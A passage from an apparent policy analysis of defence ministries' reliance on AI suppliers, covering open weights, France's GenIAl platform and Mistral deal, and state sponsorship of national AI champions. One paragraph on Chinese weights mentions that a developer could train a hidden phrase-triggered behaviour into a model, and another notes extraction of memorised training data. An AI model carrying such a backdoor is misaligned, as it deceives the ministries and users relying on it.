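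Licensed and open weights both run on the customer's machines without a connection, so they work in much the same way until there is a dispute. The supplier can then end the licence, and a ministry that kept using the software would be breaking a contract. Some licensed software also stops working without a valid key. Nobody can recall open weights after publication.

*The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) concludes that open weights, despite their apparent openness, are the best instrument of state control. It is right that a government with the weights can keep using a model regardless of the vendor's policies or whether the vendor stays in business. The paper's claim that open models have caught up with the best closed ones is less convincing, because governments that want the strongest cyber models still have to ask American companies for them.

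Open weights can also come with conditions. Meta's license for its Llama models banned military use until November 2024, when the company exempted American agencies and their contractors. Meta extended similar permission to France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and NATO bodies only in September 2025. A license can't stop a downloaded copy from running, but a defense ministry will usually want its lawyers' approval before it builds anything on the model.

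### France's own platform

France's armed forces ministry uses open-weight models for much of its office work. Its GenIAl.intradef platform is an in-house equivalent of ChatGPT. A data and AI center in the ministry's administrative secretariat began developing it in 2022, and staff gained access in stages from December 2024, according to the Bibliothèque des initiatives' *GenIAl.intradef* (2025), an entry in a government catalogue of public-sector projects. Staff can ask a chatbot questions, summarize notes and translate documents. The platform also transcribes recordings and turns scanned pages into text, according to the Ministère des Armées (2025).

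AMIAD produced the first chatbot model and adapted it to the ministry's vocabulary. The platform runs on computing capacity that the ministry bought and installed on Intradef, its internal network. LeMagIT's *Le ministère des Armées officialise son accord-cadre avec Mistral AI* (2026) reports that the platform uses open-weight models, which the ministry regularly replaces. The ministry kept development in-house partly to avoid the delays and costs of outside contractors.

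GenIAl passed 100,000 users at the end of 2025, although that number doesn't show how many use it every week. France owns the site, operates the machines and holds the weights, so no supplier can see users' questions or shut the system off. If one publisher stops releasing new models, the ministry can switch to another publisher's. This is about as close to Luzeaux's reversibility as any documented military deployment gets, but its work is mostly routine: reading notes, looking up regulations and drafting text.

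The Pentagon launched the American equivalent, GenAI.mil, in December 2025 with Google Cloud's Gemini for Government, according to *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (2025), an announcement from its digital and AI office (CDAO). Versions of ChatGPT and Grok followed. The Gemini version can handle controlled unclassified information, according to the Air Force Personnel Center's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*. The claimed contrast between these two countries therefore holds for everyday work, since American staff use closed models from outside suppliers while French staff use open ones on the ministry's own network.

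### The agreement with Mistral

On 16 December 2025, a week after GenAI.mil opened, the French defence ministry reached a framework agreement with Mistral that sets the terms for later orders. It covers Mistral's models, software and services. All the armed forces, directorates and services may use it, as may affiliated public bodies such as the Atomic Energy Commission, the aerospace research office ONERA and the navy's hydrographic service, CNA (2026) reported. The Atomic Energy Commission designs France's nuclear warheads as well as doing civilian research, but no public information connects Mistral's models with the warhead work.

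AMIAD oversees the agreement. Before its creation in 2024, the services ran their AI projects separately, according to LeMagIT. AMIAD had already announced a partnership with Mistral in March 2025, with one part for research and another for turning results into usable products. The research included robotics and models small enough to run inside equipment, according to the Ministère des Armées. Mistral AI's *Through AMIAD, the French Ministry of Defense is advancing research with Mistral* (2026) confirms that this research continued after the framework agreement.

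Mistral has promised to run its models on French infrastructure and to fine-tune them (train them further) on the ministry's data. A tuned model should handle military abbreviations and document formats better than a general one. But it may also memorize sensitive information from that data, which a persistent user can sometimes extract. The ministry therefore has to protect the tuned weights much as it protects the documents used to train them.

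France's agreement with Mistral runs for three years and its value is undisclosed, according to Army Recognition's *France Deploys Mistral AI Across Military to Accelerate Operational Decision-Making* (2026). For comparison, LeMagIT reports that the Luxembourg army's partnership with Mistral covers two contracts worth €44 million over five years. France's forces are far larger, so its agreement could be worth much more, but the sum could also be small if the ministry has placed few orders so far.

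The contract's terms on control matter more than its price, and they aren't public either. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, told the inquiry that his company either hosts a model and charges by use, or installs its software on the customer's infrastructure and charges for a licence and services. The military agreement presumably follows the second model. If the ministry is allowed to keep the tuned weights after the licence ends, it is nearly as free as it is with GenIAl. If not, a French supplier holds a veto over the ministry's use of the model, as an American supplier might have.

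The ministry and Mistral also haven't said whether the company's proprietary models will be added to GenIAl. That question became less important in October 2026, when Mistral released its new Large 4 model for download, according to Euronews' *Mistral releases latest AI model for download, giving companies more control* (2026). The ministry can now obtain the company's newest model without a special agreement, as long as it accepts the licence. It would still pay Mistral for engineers to adapt the model and for technical support when it fails.

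Army Recognition infers that the most likely early uses are translation, document searches and briefing papers. But in a May 2026 interview with the news agency AFP, Mensch said Mistral also deploys small models that can go into weapons and defense systems, such as drones, to make them more autonomous (Boursorama, *IA et défense*, 2026). A drone's model has to work even when the enemy jams the radio, so it runs on the drone's own chips and the developer can't switch it off in flight.

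Mistral could still restrict these uses by contract or training, but Mensch says it doesn't want to. He told the inquiry that the company claims no say over how the ministry uses its products, because the ministry has a democratic legitimacy that a supplier lacks. He thinks Mistral should explain how reliable its tools are and leave the decision to the army. This position is very close to the "any lawful use" term that Anthropic refused. The French ministry's freedom therefore comes partly from Mistral's policy, and the ministry would have less of it if it ran a model with restrictions like Anthropic's on the same computers.

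### The warning about Mythos

At the same hearing, Mensch warned against letting Mythos, Anthropic's strong cyber model, scan the French army's code. He called the prospect unthinkable and dependence in this field irremediable. The immediate danger is that the army would have to send its code to Anthropic's servers, and the model's answers would amount to a list of the code's weaknesses. Anthropic, an American company bound by American law, would then have that list.

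Mensch has a commercial interest in this argument. Mistral competes with Anthropic, and two weeks after the hearing he told AFP that it was developing a cybersecurity product to sell that year. He also accused an American competitor of "marketing" fear, and claimed that Mistral's own models could find all the vulnerabilities that Mythos is credited with finding. That claim is weaker than it sounds, because finding a vulnerability that someone has already described is much easier than finding it first. A fair comparison would test Mythos and Mistral's models on code that nobody had yet examined.

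Refusing such a model is also a risk, because attackers who have one may find the army's weaknesses before the army does. European companies had no access to Mythos at the time of the AFP interview. The Decoder's *Mistral CEO Arthur Mensch warns France against letting Anthropic's Mythos scan military code bases* reports that, while Mensch was warning France against depending on such models, the EU was negotiating with Anthropic and OpenAI for early access to their most capable cyber models.

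The warning is persuasive for a model on Anthropic's servers, but it would be much weaker for a copy on the army's own air-gapped machines, where the code would never leave the base. France would depend on Anthropic for new versions. That is a real problem, but a more ordinary one that armies already accept for aircraft and radios.

### American models on allied machines

Other allies have taken this approach further than France. In November 2025 Google and NATO's communications agency announced a contract for an air-gapped version of Google's cloud to serve an analysis and training center in Poland. The system can run Google's Gemini models, though it isn't clear which models the center uses. Britain's Ministry of Defence and the Bundeswehr's IT company have also ordered isolated Google clouds, and the German one is mainly for business software. NATO also bought a version of Maven, the Palantir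 toolkit that American forces use.

These systems keep data away from the supplier and prevent a sudden shutdown from abroad. But the supplier keeps its rights in the weights and decides what customers may change, and the next version has to come from the United States. Because the United States is a member of NATO, an American supplier isn't straightforwardly foreign to the alliance, whereas a British or German ministry more clearly depends on a foreign company.

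France is less of an exception than its talk of sovereignty suggests. Its forces can use software from outside Europe, but they usually limit it to non-sensitive work and run it in the military network directorate's fortified data centers, according to LeMagIT. Luzeaux mentioned another compromise, in which French companies offer cloud services based on American technology, such as Bleu with Microsoft's and S3NS with Google's. French staff can then run the service under French law, but the software still comes from the American companies.

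Canada and the UAE have the technology for more independence. The Canadian company Cohere has long sold models that customers can run privately, and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi publishes the weights of its Falcon models. Neither fact shows what the Canadian or Emirati armed forces use.

### Ukraine's mixture and China's weights

Ukraine has the strongest reasons to care about control over its systems, but it still uses a mix of foreign and domestic technology. Its forces use Palantir's software alongside Delta, a battlefield information system developed in Ukraine. The government's public-services assistant runs on Google's Gemini. The digital ministry and the telecoms company Kyivstar chose Google's open-weight Gemma as the base for a national language model. Adapting an existing model is much cheaper than training one from scratch.

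*Sovereign Large Language Models* (Bondarenko, Lushnei and colleagues, 2025) argued for a national Ukrainian model, largely to protect data and reduce reliance on foreign technology. It found that other countries often adapt existing models too. A Ukrainian version of Gemma fits this approach, since Google can't take back a copy that Ukraine already has. The model is adapted to Ukrainian and controlled by Ukraine, though its origin is American. The project is mainly civilian, and little public evidence shows which language models Ukrainian units use at the front.

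The war has also shown that keeping computers inside the country can be a mistake. Luzeaux told the inquiry that Russia had bombed or disabled Ukrainian data centers in the first days of the invasion. Ukraine later allowed Delta to run on cloud servers abroad, giving up some control over location to put the system where Russian missiles were less likely to reach it. But relying on other countries also carries risk. In March 2025, Washington suspended Ukraine's access to commercial satellite images provided through an American government program.

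Chinese open-weight models pose a problem for anyone who equates sovereignty with holding a model's weights. Grogan notes that in early 2026 most of the leading open reasoning models came from Chinese institutions. A ministry could download one, run it on an air-gapped network and retrain it, and Beijing could neither see the ministry's queries nor switch the model off. By these measures, an ally would be freer using a Chinese model than subscribing to an American one.

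Few defense ministries would be comfortable using Chinese weights for military work, and no allied force is publicly known to do so. One reason is that a developer could train a model to behave differently when its input contains a particular phrase, and inspecting billions of weights is a poor way to detect this. Luzeaux made a similar point about open-source software, which he called both an answer and a vulnerability. His example was widely used low-level code maintained by a small group of programmers at the Russian company Yandex. Users can in principle read such code, but many can't check all of it.

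South Korea has applied a stricter standard to a civilian project. In January 2026 the government dropped Naver from its competition to build a national model after the company used a component from Alibaba's Qwen. The component had open weights, so Alibaba couldn't have withdrawn it. The government evidently wanted proof that Korean engineers could build the whole model, which is a different goal from running one without a supplier's permission.

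### Open weights inside the Pentagon

American forces have also shown interest in open weights. In May 2026, the Pentagon cleared Nvidia and Reflection, among other companies, for classified networks. Besides selling chips, Nvidia publishes the weights of its Nemotron models, and Reflection's founders set out to build open models that could compete with Chinese ones. Boursorama reports that the Pentagon chose these suppliers for classified operations that extend to the battlefield. There is no public information on how much classified work their models do, so the agreements show little more than that the Pentagon wants the option of using them.

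The Pentagon wants that option for much the same reason as France. The dispute with Anthropic had shown that an American supplier could refuse too, and open weights protect against any supplier's refusal. The Pentagon is also interested in owning its hardware, as its $4.2 billion request for sovereign infrastructure showed, and its most secret networks are already cut off from the public internet. Air gaps and open weights are therefore not unique to the allies, although France seems to have used open models more routinely.

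The United States and France differ more clearly in their legal power over suppliers. If the US government worries that a supplier might disable a model, it can order the company to ask permission first, as the presidential memo of June 2026 did. The French government can't give Google or Anthropic such an order, but it can use a supplier that is subject to French law, and it can requisition a company's services in a defense emergency. With open weights, it may not need the supplier's cooperation.

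Mensch makes this a selling point. In November 2026 he promoted "sovereign AI" with guarantees of business continuity to technology executives in California, according to Boursorama's *Un projet personnel de Macron* (2026). He had told the inquiry to think of sovereignty as bargaining power, because a country that imports all its digital services has nothing to threaten the exporter with. On that view, France only has to make enough itself that cutting it off would be expensive for the exporter.

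A French AI supplier makes only France independent. Luxembourg, which buys from Mistral, still relies on a foreign supplier, although a fellow EU member seems less likely to cut it off. In October 2026 France failed to win EU funding for Arcadia, a military command-and-control project involving Mistral, Thales and Safran. La Lettre's *How France's military AI programme came unstuck in Brussels* (2026) reports that the project seemed too French, although the bidders included about ten manufacturers from several countries. Germany's military could reasonably question how much more independence a French system would give it than an American one.

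The claim about deployment is therefore right about France, at least for routine work, but unproven for the allies as a group. Britain, Germany and NATO have bought American systems with stronger isolation. Across the allies, the best available model usually belongs to a company in another country, so they have to consider whether they will be allowed to use it, a concern Americans mostly don't have.

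### What independence costs

The most obvious drawback is a weaker model. In October 2026 Mensch claimed that Mistral was only months from catching up with the American leaders, according to Journal du Net's *Arthur Mensch affirme que Mistral va rattraper les géants américains de l'IA*. Even if he is right, he was admitting that Mistral was still behind. He also said that Mistral had trained Large 4 with 2% of the resources some competitors use. This is impressive if Large 4 is nearly as good as their models, but it also shows how much more those competitors can spend on the next one.

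Computing power explains much of the gap. According to Journal du Net's *A son premier sommet, Mistral se mue en full-stack AI company*, Mistral planned to have 200 megawatts by the end of 2027 and 1 gigawatt by 2030, and put its total infrastructure investment at €4 billion. Mensch gave the inquiry a date of 2029 for the gigawatt and estimated that a gigawatt costs $50 billion over five years, so Mistral would have to find many times what it has invested so far. He told the deputies that even a gigawatt would not be enough.

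The gap matters more for some tasks than for others. A model that is a year behind can still translate a maintenance manual well. In cyber defense, a model slightly worse than the attacker's may miss a hole the attacker finds. A ministry could reasonably accept a weaker model for translation and an American one, on an air-gapped network, for cyber defense.

Updates take longer on an isolated network because someone has to carry in the new version, test it and approve it, whereas a developer can change a model on its own servers overnight. If a defense ministry has tuned the old model on its own documents, it may have to repeat that work on the new one. The developer also can't see failures on the network, so an error that French staff officers encounter may remain in the next release unless they report it. Some of the delay in updating is useful, since an army may not want a tool's behavior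 to change during an operation.

None of these arrangements removes the dependence on American hardware. Mensch said that Europe "obviously" couldn't compete in AI without suppliers from outside Europe. The French Ministère des Armées said it had turned to the American company Hewlett Packard Enterprise and France's Orange for what it called Europe's most powerful classified AI supercomputer, at Mont-Valérien, just outside Paris. Luzeaux pointed out that even network routers come mostly from American or Chinese companies, and that outsiders can control the routers' software remotely.

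The chips France already has will keep working if relations with Washington deteriorate, but the ministry will eventually need new ones, and American companies design most of the chips that train large models. In January 2025 the Biden administration published a rule that would have limited exports of advanced AI chips to most countries. The rule exempted France and some other allies but not Poland, which is also in NATO. The Trump administration dropped it that May. If it had survived, a Polish ministry with its own weights, engineers and data center would still have had to fit large chip orders within an American quota.

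## State sponsorship and ordinary contracts

The French state is both a customer and a backer of Mistral. A public bank owns some of the company's shares and has lent it money, and the president has asked large French companies to work with it. The claim that allied governments sponsor a national champion, while the United States just buys what it needs, depends heavily on this one example.

### Five roles a government can take

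As a customer, a government pays for something it wants to use, and it can stop ordering. As a funder, it gives a company grants, loans or computing time without getting a product in return. As a promoter, it uses diplomacy, introductions and lobbying to win the company business or favorable rules. As an owner, it holds shares, which may bring votes, a board seat or a veto over a sale. As a regulator, it sets rules the company must obey.

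A relationship is contract-driven if it rests mainly on buying, and state-championed if the government combines several roles, such as customer, shareholder and promoter. Every government regulates, so regulation distinguishes countries only when officials use it to help or pressure a particular company. Each additional role makes it harder for the government to leave the relationship. A ministry that only buys software can switch suppliers when the contract ends, but if the government has also bought the supplier's shares and praised it abroad, switching means taking a loss on the shares and admitting a mistake.

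The table covers the first four roles. A dash means there is no clear public evidence of the role, though it may still exist.

| Country | Military customer | Funder | Promoter | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | Framework agreement with Mistral | Public bank's share of a loan to Mistral | President and ministers, for Mistral | Minority stake in Mistral through the same bank |
| Canada | Two navy contracts with Cohere | Up to C$240 million for Cohere's computing | Prime minister and ministers, for Cohere | Stake in Cohere of up to C$1.6 billion |
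| South Korea | – | Processors and data for competing teams | For the program as a whole | – |
| Japan | – | Computing subsidies for many developers | For domestic models in general | – |
| UAE | – | State research budget and investment funds | For G42 and the state's own models | State institute; state-linked company |
| United Kingdom | Palantir, Google and others | £500 million for British AI companies | Mostly for American investment in Britain | Some stakes in startups |
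| Germany | Drone and aircraft contracts with Helsing | – | For Cohere's merger with Aleph Alpha | – |
| United States | Several rival developers | – | For American AI exports in general | Stake in the chipmaker Intel |

Most of the money in the middle columns is civilian. A grant for a data center may help a company do military work later, but it doesn't require the company to do any.

### France and Mistral

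People close to the French state were involved in Mistral from its launch in 2023. Its advisers and major shareholders at the time included Cédric O, a former minister under President Emmanuel Macron, according to Fortune's *Mistral's secret powerbroker keeps Europe's AI hopes alive* (2025). Some of its early backers had first wanted a non-profit with state support, but they built a company instead.

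Bpifrance, the public investment bank, took part in Mistral's €105 million first funding round, according to a Politico investigation published in Bulgarian as 24 Chasa's *Макрон издигна водещият европейски конкурент на OpenAI*. The bank invested again in September 2025, according to Caisse des Dépôts' *Mistral AI raises €1.7B to accelerate technological progress with AI* (2025). Observer's *Arthur Mensch's Mistral Is Europe's Best Bet for Sovereign A.I.* (2026) reports that in March 2026 Bpifrance joined HSBC and other banks in lending Mistral $830 million for a data center near Paris with more than 13,000 Nvidia chips.

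This doesn't give the state control. Clubic's *Mistral AI, championne française de l'IA* reports that the three founders hold about 35.5% and the early French investors, including Bpifrance, together hold a little over 27%. Those figures predate a €3 billion funding round in September 2026, which diluted shareholders who didn't buy more.

Macron has done more for Mistral as a promoter. In June 2025 the company announced a partnership with Nvidia to build computing infrastructure. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said on stage that he had told Macron that Mistral needed the backing of France's largest companies. By Huang's account, which The American Bazaar also reported, Macron asked which ones and offered to call them. BNP Paribas, Orange, SNCF and Thales then declared an interest. The state owns all of SNCF and large stakes in Orange and Thales, so a call from the president probably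 influenced them more than a sales pitch would have. Macron celebrated the deal with a dinner for Huang at the Élysée Palace, according to Bloomberg's *Europe Seeks AI Independence to Avoid Tech 'Colony'* (2025).

The prime minister's office put both Mensch and O on the expert commission that drafted France's AI strategy, so Mistral helped write a plan intended to benefit it. O also lobbied in Brussels in 2023 for lighter rules in the EU's AI Act. Some legislators accused him of a conflict of interest, and Thierry Breton, then the EU's commissioner for the internal market, complained that Mistral was defending its business rather than the general interest. That autumn, France, Germany and Italy argued that developers of general-purpose models should largely regulate themselves.

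Three years later Macron sounded stricter. In a video address in November 2026, he proposed that AI systems be audited and certified before release, roughly as toys are, and praised Mistral as one of the few companies in the world working on frontier models (Focus' *ШІ потрібно перевіряти, як іграшки*). A government that promotes a company and also certifies its products has an obvious reason to go easy on it. No certification scheme exists yet, so there is no way to tell whether France would.

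President Macron's role in Mistral's success is easily overstated. Lautier points out in *Macron, meilleur VRP de Mistral ?* that the Politico investigation documents political support but does not show that this support explains all of the company's commercial success. Politico spoke to about a dozen officials and industry figures, and Mistral declined to respond. ASML, the Dutch maker of chip machinery, invested €1.3 billion in Mistral in 2025. Its finance director said ASML did so because it would use Mistral's models in its own products.

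When reports of talks between Apple and Mistral appeared in 2025, the Élysée and the French embassy in Washington had to ask Mistral whether they were true, which a controlling owner would not have had to do. Mistral assured them that there had been no talks at the highest level. The government could probably have blocked a sale, though, because France screens foreign takeovers of companies in sensitive technologies, including AI. A parliamentary report in July 2026 proposed giving the state a "golden share" in Mistral, a special share with a say over any sale, but Lautier notes that this is still only a proposal.

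### Defense AI as an essential security interest

On 19 June 2026 the armed forces minister, Catherine Vautrin, designated defense AI an essential security interest of France. She announced this at the opening of AMIAD's new building in Bruz, Brittany, and said the designation put AI on the same level as nuclear deterrence, intelligence and cryptography.

The designation mainly affects procurement. EU law normally requires a ministry to advertise large contracts and to treat bidders from all member states equally. Article 346 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets a state depart from these rules for arms and other war material when its essential security interests require it. The Ministère des Armées communiqué *La France désigne l'intelligence artificielle de défense comme intérêt essentiel de sécurité* (2026) refers only to exceptional mechanisms that European law allows,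 presumably those under Article 346. Vautrin said purchases that used to take months could take weeks when necessary.

How much this helps Mistral is uncertain. The communiqué defines defense AI as AI built into systems that permit the use or suppression of force. A chatbot that summarizes notes for a personnel office doesn't obviously qualify, and much of Mistral's known work for the ministry is closer to that than to weapons. But Vautrin also mentioned cybersecurity and intelligence, which suggests that the ministry will interpret the definition broadly. The EU's Court of Justice may be stricter, since it has long required states to justify each use of the exception rather than simply invoke security.

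The designation also names no company. Vautrin presented it as a way to bring in new suppliers faster, particularly startups, so it could help Mistral's rivals. AMIAD has to work out the details. Mistral already had its framework agreement six months before the announcement.

France buys defense AI from companies other than Mistral. On 10 December 2025, less than a week before it signed with Mistral, the French procurement agency announced a contract with Airbus Defence and Space worth up to €50 million. Kozlowskyj (2025), in *Airbus's AI Contract with the French Military*, describes the first phase as adding AI to Spationav, a maritime surveillance system, by merging satellite data with ground sensor readings. Later phases should cover intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and telecommunications networks.

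The Airbus contract resembles ordinary procurement in having a named system, a price ceiling and phases, but the customer is also a part-owner, because France, Germany and Spain together own about a quarter of Airbus. French governments have held shares in their arms suppliers for decades. The treatment of Mistral, which also sells to banks and shipping lines, extends this practice more than it sets a new policy for AI.

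### Canada and Cohere

Canada now has a clearer ownership role than France. On 29 October 2026 Prime Minister Mark Carney announced that the federal government would invest up to C$1.6 billion (about €1 billion) in Cohere. According to BetaKit's *Feds to buy stake in Cohere via planned $7-billion Series E*, the money will come through the Canada Development Investment Corporation, which manages assets for the government.

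Canada had started with smaller steps. In 2024 it promised Cohere up to C$240 million for computing. It completed that agreement in March 2025, and Government of Canada (2025) described it as part of a C$725 million project. In August 2025 the two signed a memorandum on using AI in public services, but it was non-binding and not itself a contract, as BetaKit's *Feds sign new agreement with Cohere to explore AI uses* reported. That autumn the industry minister, Mélanie Joly, said the government would make Cohere "a Canadian champion".

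The investment requires Cohere to keep its headquarters and incorporation in Canada, create at least 1,000 technical jobs, commit at least C$1.7 billion to computing infrastructure by 2030 and continue working with the Canadian AI Safety Institute (Global News' *Ottawa to invest up to $1.6B in Canadian AI firm Cohere*). The government will pay in stages as Cohere reaches targets for jobs and revenue. The AI minister, Evan Solomon, declined to give the commercial terms.

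BetaKit's *Cohere deal won't be last time feds take stake* quotes Solomon as saying that the deal gave Canadians "a seat at the table to control and build this technology". The funding round values Cohere at C$35.7 billion, so the full C$1.6 billion would buy about 4.5% of the company. That is too little to outvote the major shareholders, so "control" seems too strong unless the undisclosed terms include a board seat or a veto.

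The Canadian armed forces appear to be a small customer of Cohere. The company has two contracts with the Royal Canadian Navy related to keeping patrol and support ships ready for service, according to Mondaq's *Cohere Joins Forces With Thales Canada To Advance Defence-Focused AI*. In May 2026, Cohere also agreed to test its software for mission planning and training with the defense contractor Calian. Calian and Cohere (2026) describe this as a collaboration to "evaluate and integrate" AI, which falls short of a military order. The public record therefore shows Canada spending far more to own part of Cohere than to use its products for defense.

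Cohere is also looking for customers in the United States, the country Canada wants to depend on less. In July 2026 it made the American company Carahsoft a distributor of its software to US government agencies (Cohere and Carahsoft, 2026). Cohere already had US security approval to handle sensitive unclassified data in the cloud. Carney has justified supporting Canadian AI by citing the danger of relying on foreign suppliers, but US agencies that buy from Cohere would be relying on one themselves.

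Germany also has a claim on Cohere. In April 2026, the company agreed to combine with Germany's Aleph Alpha, with the support of both governments, and the Schwarz Group, a German retailer that owns part of Aleph Alpha, pledged €500 million. BetaKit's *Cohere to acquire Germany's Aleph Alpha in sovereign AI play* cites an unnamed source who said that Cohere was really buying the smaller company and would remain majority Canadian-owned. The two were still completing the merger at the end of October. ITPro's *No government or enterprise should have to choose between capable AI* lists headquarters in both Berlin and Toronto for the combined company. The label "Canadian champion" does not establish which government would prevail if the two disagreed about the company, for example over exports.

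### South Korea, Japan and the United Arab Emirates

South Korea sponsors AI developers through a competition. In August 2025 its science ministry chose five teams, led by Naver, LG, SK Telecom, the startup Upstage and the games company NC, and offered them state-funded processors and data. It planned to drop the weaker teams at regular reviews until two were left. At the first review it dropped NC, and it also dropped Naver, the country's best-known internet company, because of the Alibaba component. Dropping Naver shows that the government is willing to abandon even a prominent company it sponsors. It can do this partly because the sponsored work is still in development and no ministry depends on the result yet.

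Japan divides its subsidies among more companies. Since 2024 the economy ministry's GENIAC program has subsidized computing for many developers, including Sakana AI. In late 2025 the Japanese press reported a much larger plan to spend about ¥1 trillion over five years on a domestic model involving SoftBank and other companies. Both programs are civilian, and neither makes Sakana a national champion of the French kind.

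In the UAE, it is hard to separate the state sponsor from the company. The Technology Innovation Institute, which makes the Falcon models, belongs to an Abu Dhabi government research council. G42 is formally a company, but its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is also the country's national security adviser and the president's brother. If the armed forces wanted G42 to drop a usage limit, the negotiators for both might report to Sheikh Tahnoon.

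Emirati state money also supports leading AI companies in other countries. MGX, an investment company set up by G42 and the Abu Dhabi fund Mubadala, joined Bpifrance, Mistral and Nvidia in a venture to build a large AI campus in France, according to École Polytechnique's *MGX, Bpifrance, Mistral AI, and NVIDIA Launch Joint Venture* (2025). Clubic reports that Mubadala also owns shares in Mistral. MGX has invested in OpenAI and Anthropic as well. A developer's state shareholders therefore don't reliably show which government it serves.

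### Britain and Germany as exceptions

Britain fits the claim about national champions least well. In 2025 its government signed voluntary agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind on public services, research and investment. The agreements are mainly civilian, and Anthropic and OpenAI are clearly American.

The Ministry of Defence's partnership with Palantir has more to do with the armed forces. Desmarais reports in *Europe's AI defence revolution* that the American company would invest up to £1.5 billion in Britain. It is promising this money in the hope of selling to the British government, which is nearly the reverse of what happened in Canada. Britain's own fund of up to £500 million for domestic AI companies is for the sector as a whole. Faculty, a British company that does defense work, agreed in January 2026 to join the consulting company Accenture, and this caused far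 less alarm than there was in Paris over Apple.

Germany's relationship with Helsing is fairly close to the American pattern. A 2023 contract covers AI for the Future Combat Air System, the planned European fighter, and another, on which Helsing works with Saab's German subsidiary, covers electronic warfare for the Eurofighter. In 2026 the Bundeswehr ordered attack drones from Helsing for about €269 million. The whole framework could be worth up to €1.46 billion, according to press reports. But the rest is optional, and the Bundestag's budget committee has to approve defense purchases above €25 million, so Helsing can't count on it.

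The Bundeswehr gave a similar first order to Stark, a younger German drone company, so the ministry can compare prices and performance and has another supplier if Helsing disappoints. Both companies are German, so nationality evidently played some part. But preferring domestic bidders, as the Pentagon also does, isn't the same as sponsoring one of them.

The German government acts as a customer toward drone makers, but it promoted a model developer by supporting Aleph Alpha's merger with Cohere. The number of capable companies explains this difference better than national style does. Several German companies can build an attack drone, so a ministry can make them compete. Very few companies outside the United States and China can train a large general-purpose model, so a government that wants such a company at home has to help it stay in business.

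### The other roles Washington plays

Allied governments differ from one another more than the claim suggests, and the US government does more than buy from AI companies. Since July 2025 it has run a program to sell packages of American chips, cloud services and models abroad, with help from federal lenders. When an interviewer in California suggested in November 2026 that Mistral was Macron's personal project, Mensch replied that the US president also promotes American technology around the world, rather aggressively (Boursorama). Mensch has an interest in making his own company's treatment look normal, but his point about the US is correct.

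Under President Trump, the US government also took about 10% of the chipmaker Intel, a larger percentage than Canada will have in Cohere, but it doesn't appear to own part of any frontier AI developer. Those developers have had so much private money available that they hardly needed the government's.

The American government differs most from the others in how hard it presses its own suppliers. Hegseth's designation of Anthropic was the most extreme case, but the pressure hasn't been only military. In June 2026, three months after the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic as a security risk, another part of the government considered its models too valuable for foreigners to use. It imposed export controls that required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals away from its Fable and Mythos models, and the company suspended access to both for a time, Observer reports. Boursorama's *IA* (2026), an AFP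 report, says Washington cited national security.

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is a milder form of the same relationship. Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it. The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee on safety, according to the Associated Press report *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to "self-police" AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding".

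The accord between the president and six chief executives was not ordinary procurement, and it is hard to say how voluntary it was. All six companies either sell to the government or need its permission to export, and they had spent the year watching what happened to Anthropic, the one that said no. Anthropic signed while its case against the Pentagon was still in the courts. But several of the companies had asked for common safety rules that month, so some may have been glad to sign.

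So the contrast holds for France and Canada, where the government has combined several roles in support of one company. It doesn't hold for Britain or for Germany's drone contracts, and the UAE's arrangement is closer to state ownership than to sponsorship. The US government also does much more than buy AI, but it promotes the American industry as a whole instead of picking one developer. It can let companies compete for its contracts because the country has several of them.

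### What sponsorship does to bargaining

The Pentagon could replace Anthropic with a rival, but France has no second developer of Mistral's standing. State sponsorship also makes it harder for the French ministry to exclude Mistral, because Bpifrance's stake in it would lose value and the president would have to explain what had gone wrong with a company he had praised for years. A national champion can therefore probably miss a deadline or hold out for a better price without being dropped.

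But the champion also depends on the state. In *Soutenir l'innovation de défense est un enjeu de souveraineté nationale*, Szego describes defense as a market with a single buyer, in which suppliers depend entirely on public orders. She adds that technologies with both civilian and military uses are making this less clear-cut. The single-buyer description fits Helsing better than Mistral, which can sell the same model to the military and to a bank.

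Mistral and Cohere also have more investors and customers than one might expect of national champions, and neither would collapse if its government stopped buying. Samsung and the EU's Scaleup Europe Fund led Mistral's €3 billion round, and the company counts more than 125 global enterprises among its customers (ITPro's *Samsung backs Mistral in record-breaking €3 billion funding round*). Luxembourg, whose army already buys from Mistral, became a shareholder in the same round. In July 2026 Microsoft agreed to help pay for Mistral's data centers. Cohere's investors include Nvidia and a Saudi Aramco fund, and the company claims 300 customers (Cohere, 2026).

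The political help would be harder to replace. A Korean electronics company cannot call the head of SNCF on Mistral's behalf or argue for it at an EU summit. Mistral owes some of its best introductions to the president, which gives it a reason not to embarrass his defense ministry. That might be part of why Mistral claims no say over the army's use of its models, although Mensch presents this as a matter of principle and there is no evidence that anyone pressed him.

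Canada's terms are more informative because some of them are public. The published conditions cover headquarters, jobs, computing and safety research. None gives the government a say over Cohere's usage limits or obliges the company to accept military work. Officials could still use the staged payments to put pressure on the company, and the undisclosed terms could include provisions of either kind. On the available evidence, though, Canada has used its money to keep Cohere in the country, not to make it more obedient to the armed forces.

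Sponsorship also depends on who is in office. France elects a new president in the spring of 2027, and Macron can't run again. Mensch said in California that he had met most of the candidates and expected strong European support to continue, but a successor could end the phone calls and dinners immediately. The ministry's three-year agreement with Mistral runs until late 2028, more than a year into the next president's term, so an ordinary contract may be the more durable form of support.

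### Mensch's complaint about public procurement

Mensch, who heads the national champion Mistral AI, told the French parliamentary inquiry on digital sovereignty on 12 May 2026 that Europe had about two years to secure a meaningful share of the value that AI would create (*Mistral AI CEO Mensch to French Lawmakers*, The French Tech Journal, 2026). Szczepanski (2026), in *AI*, lists among Mensch's complaints that Europe fails to use public procurement as an industrial weapon. In effect, he was asking governments to buy more European AI.

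According to Paperjam's *Luxembourg held up as an example by Arthur Mensch*, Mensch supported this by arguing that the public sector accounts for half of Europe's GDP, so its purchases should serve European companies. The figure is misleading because roughly half of GDP is everything European governments spend, including pensions and teachers' salaries. The European Commission estimates that they spend around 14% of GDP on purchases from companies, and only a small part of that could go on AI. Mensch would also benefit most from the policy he recommends.

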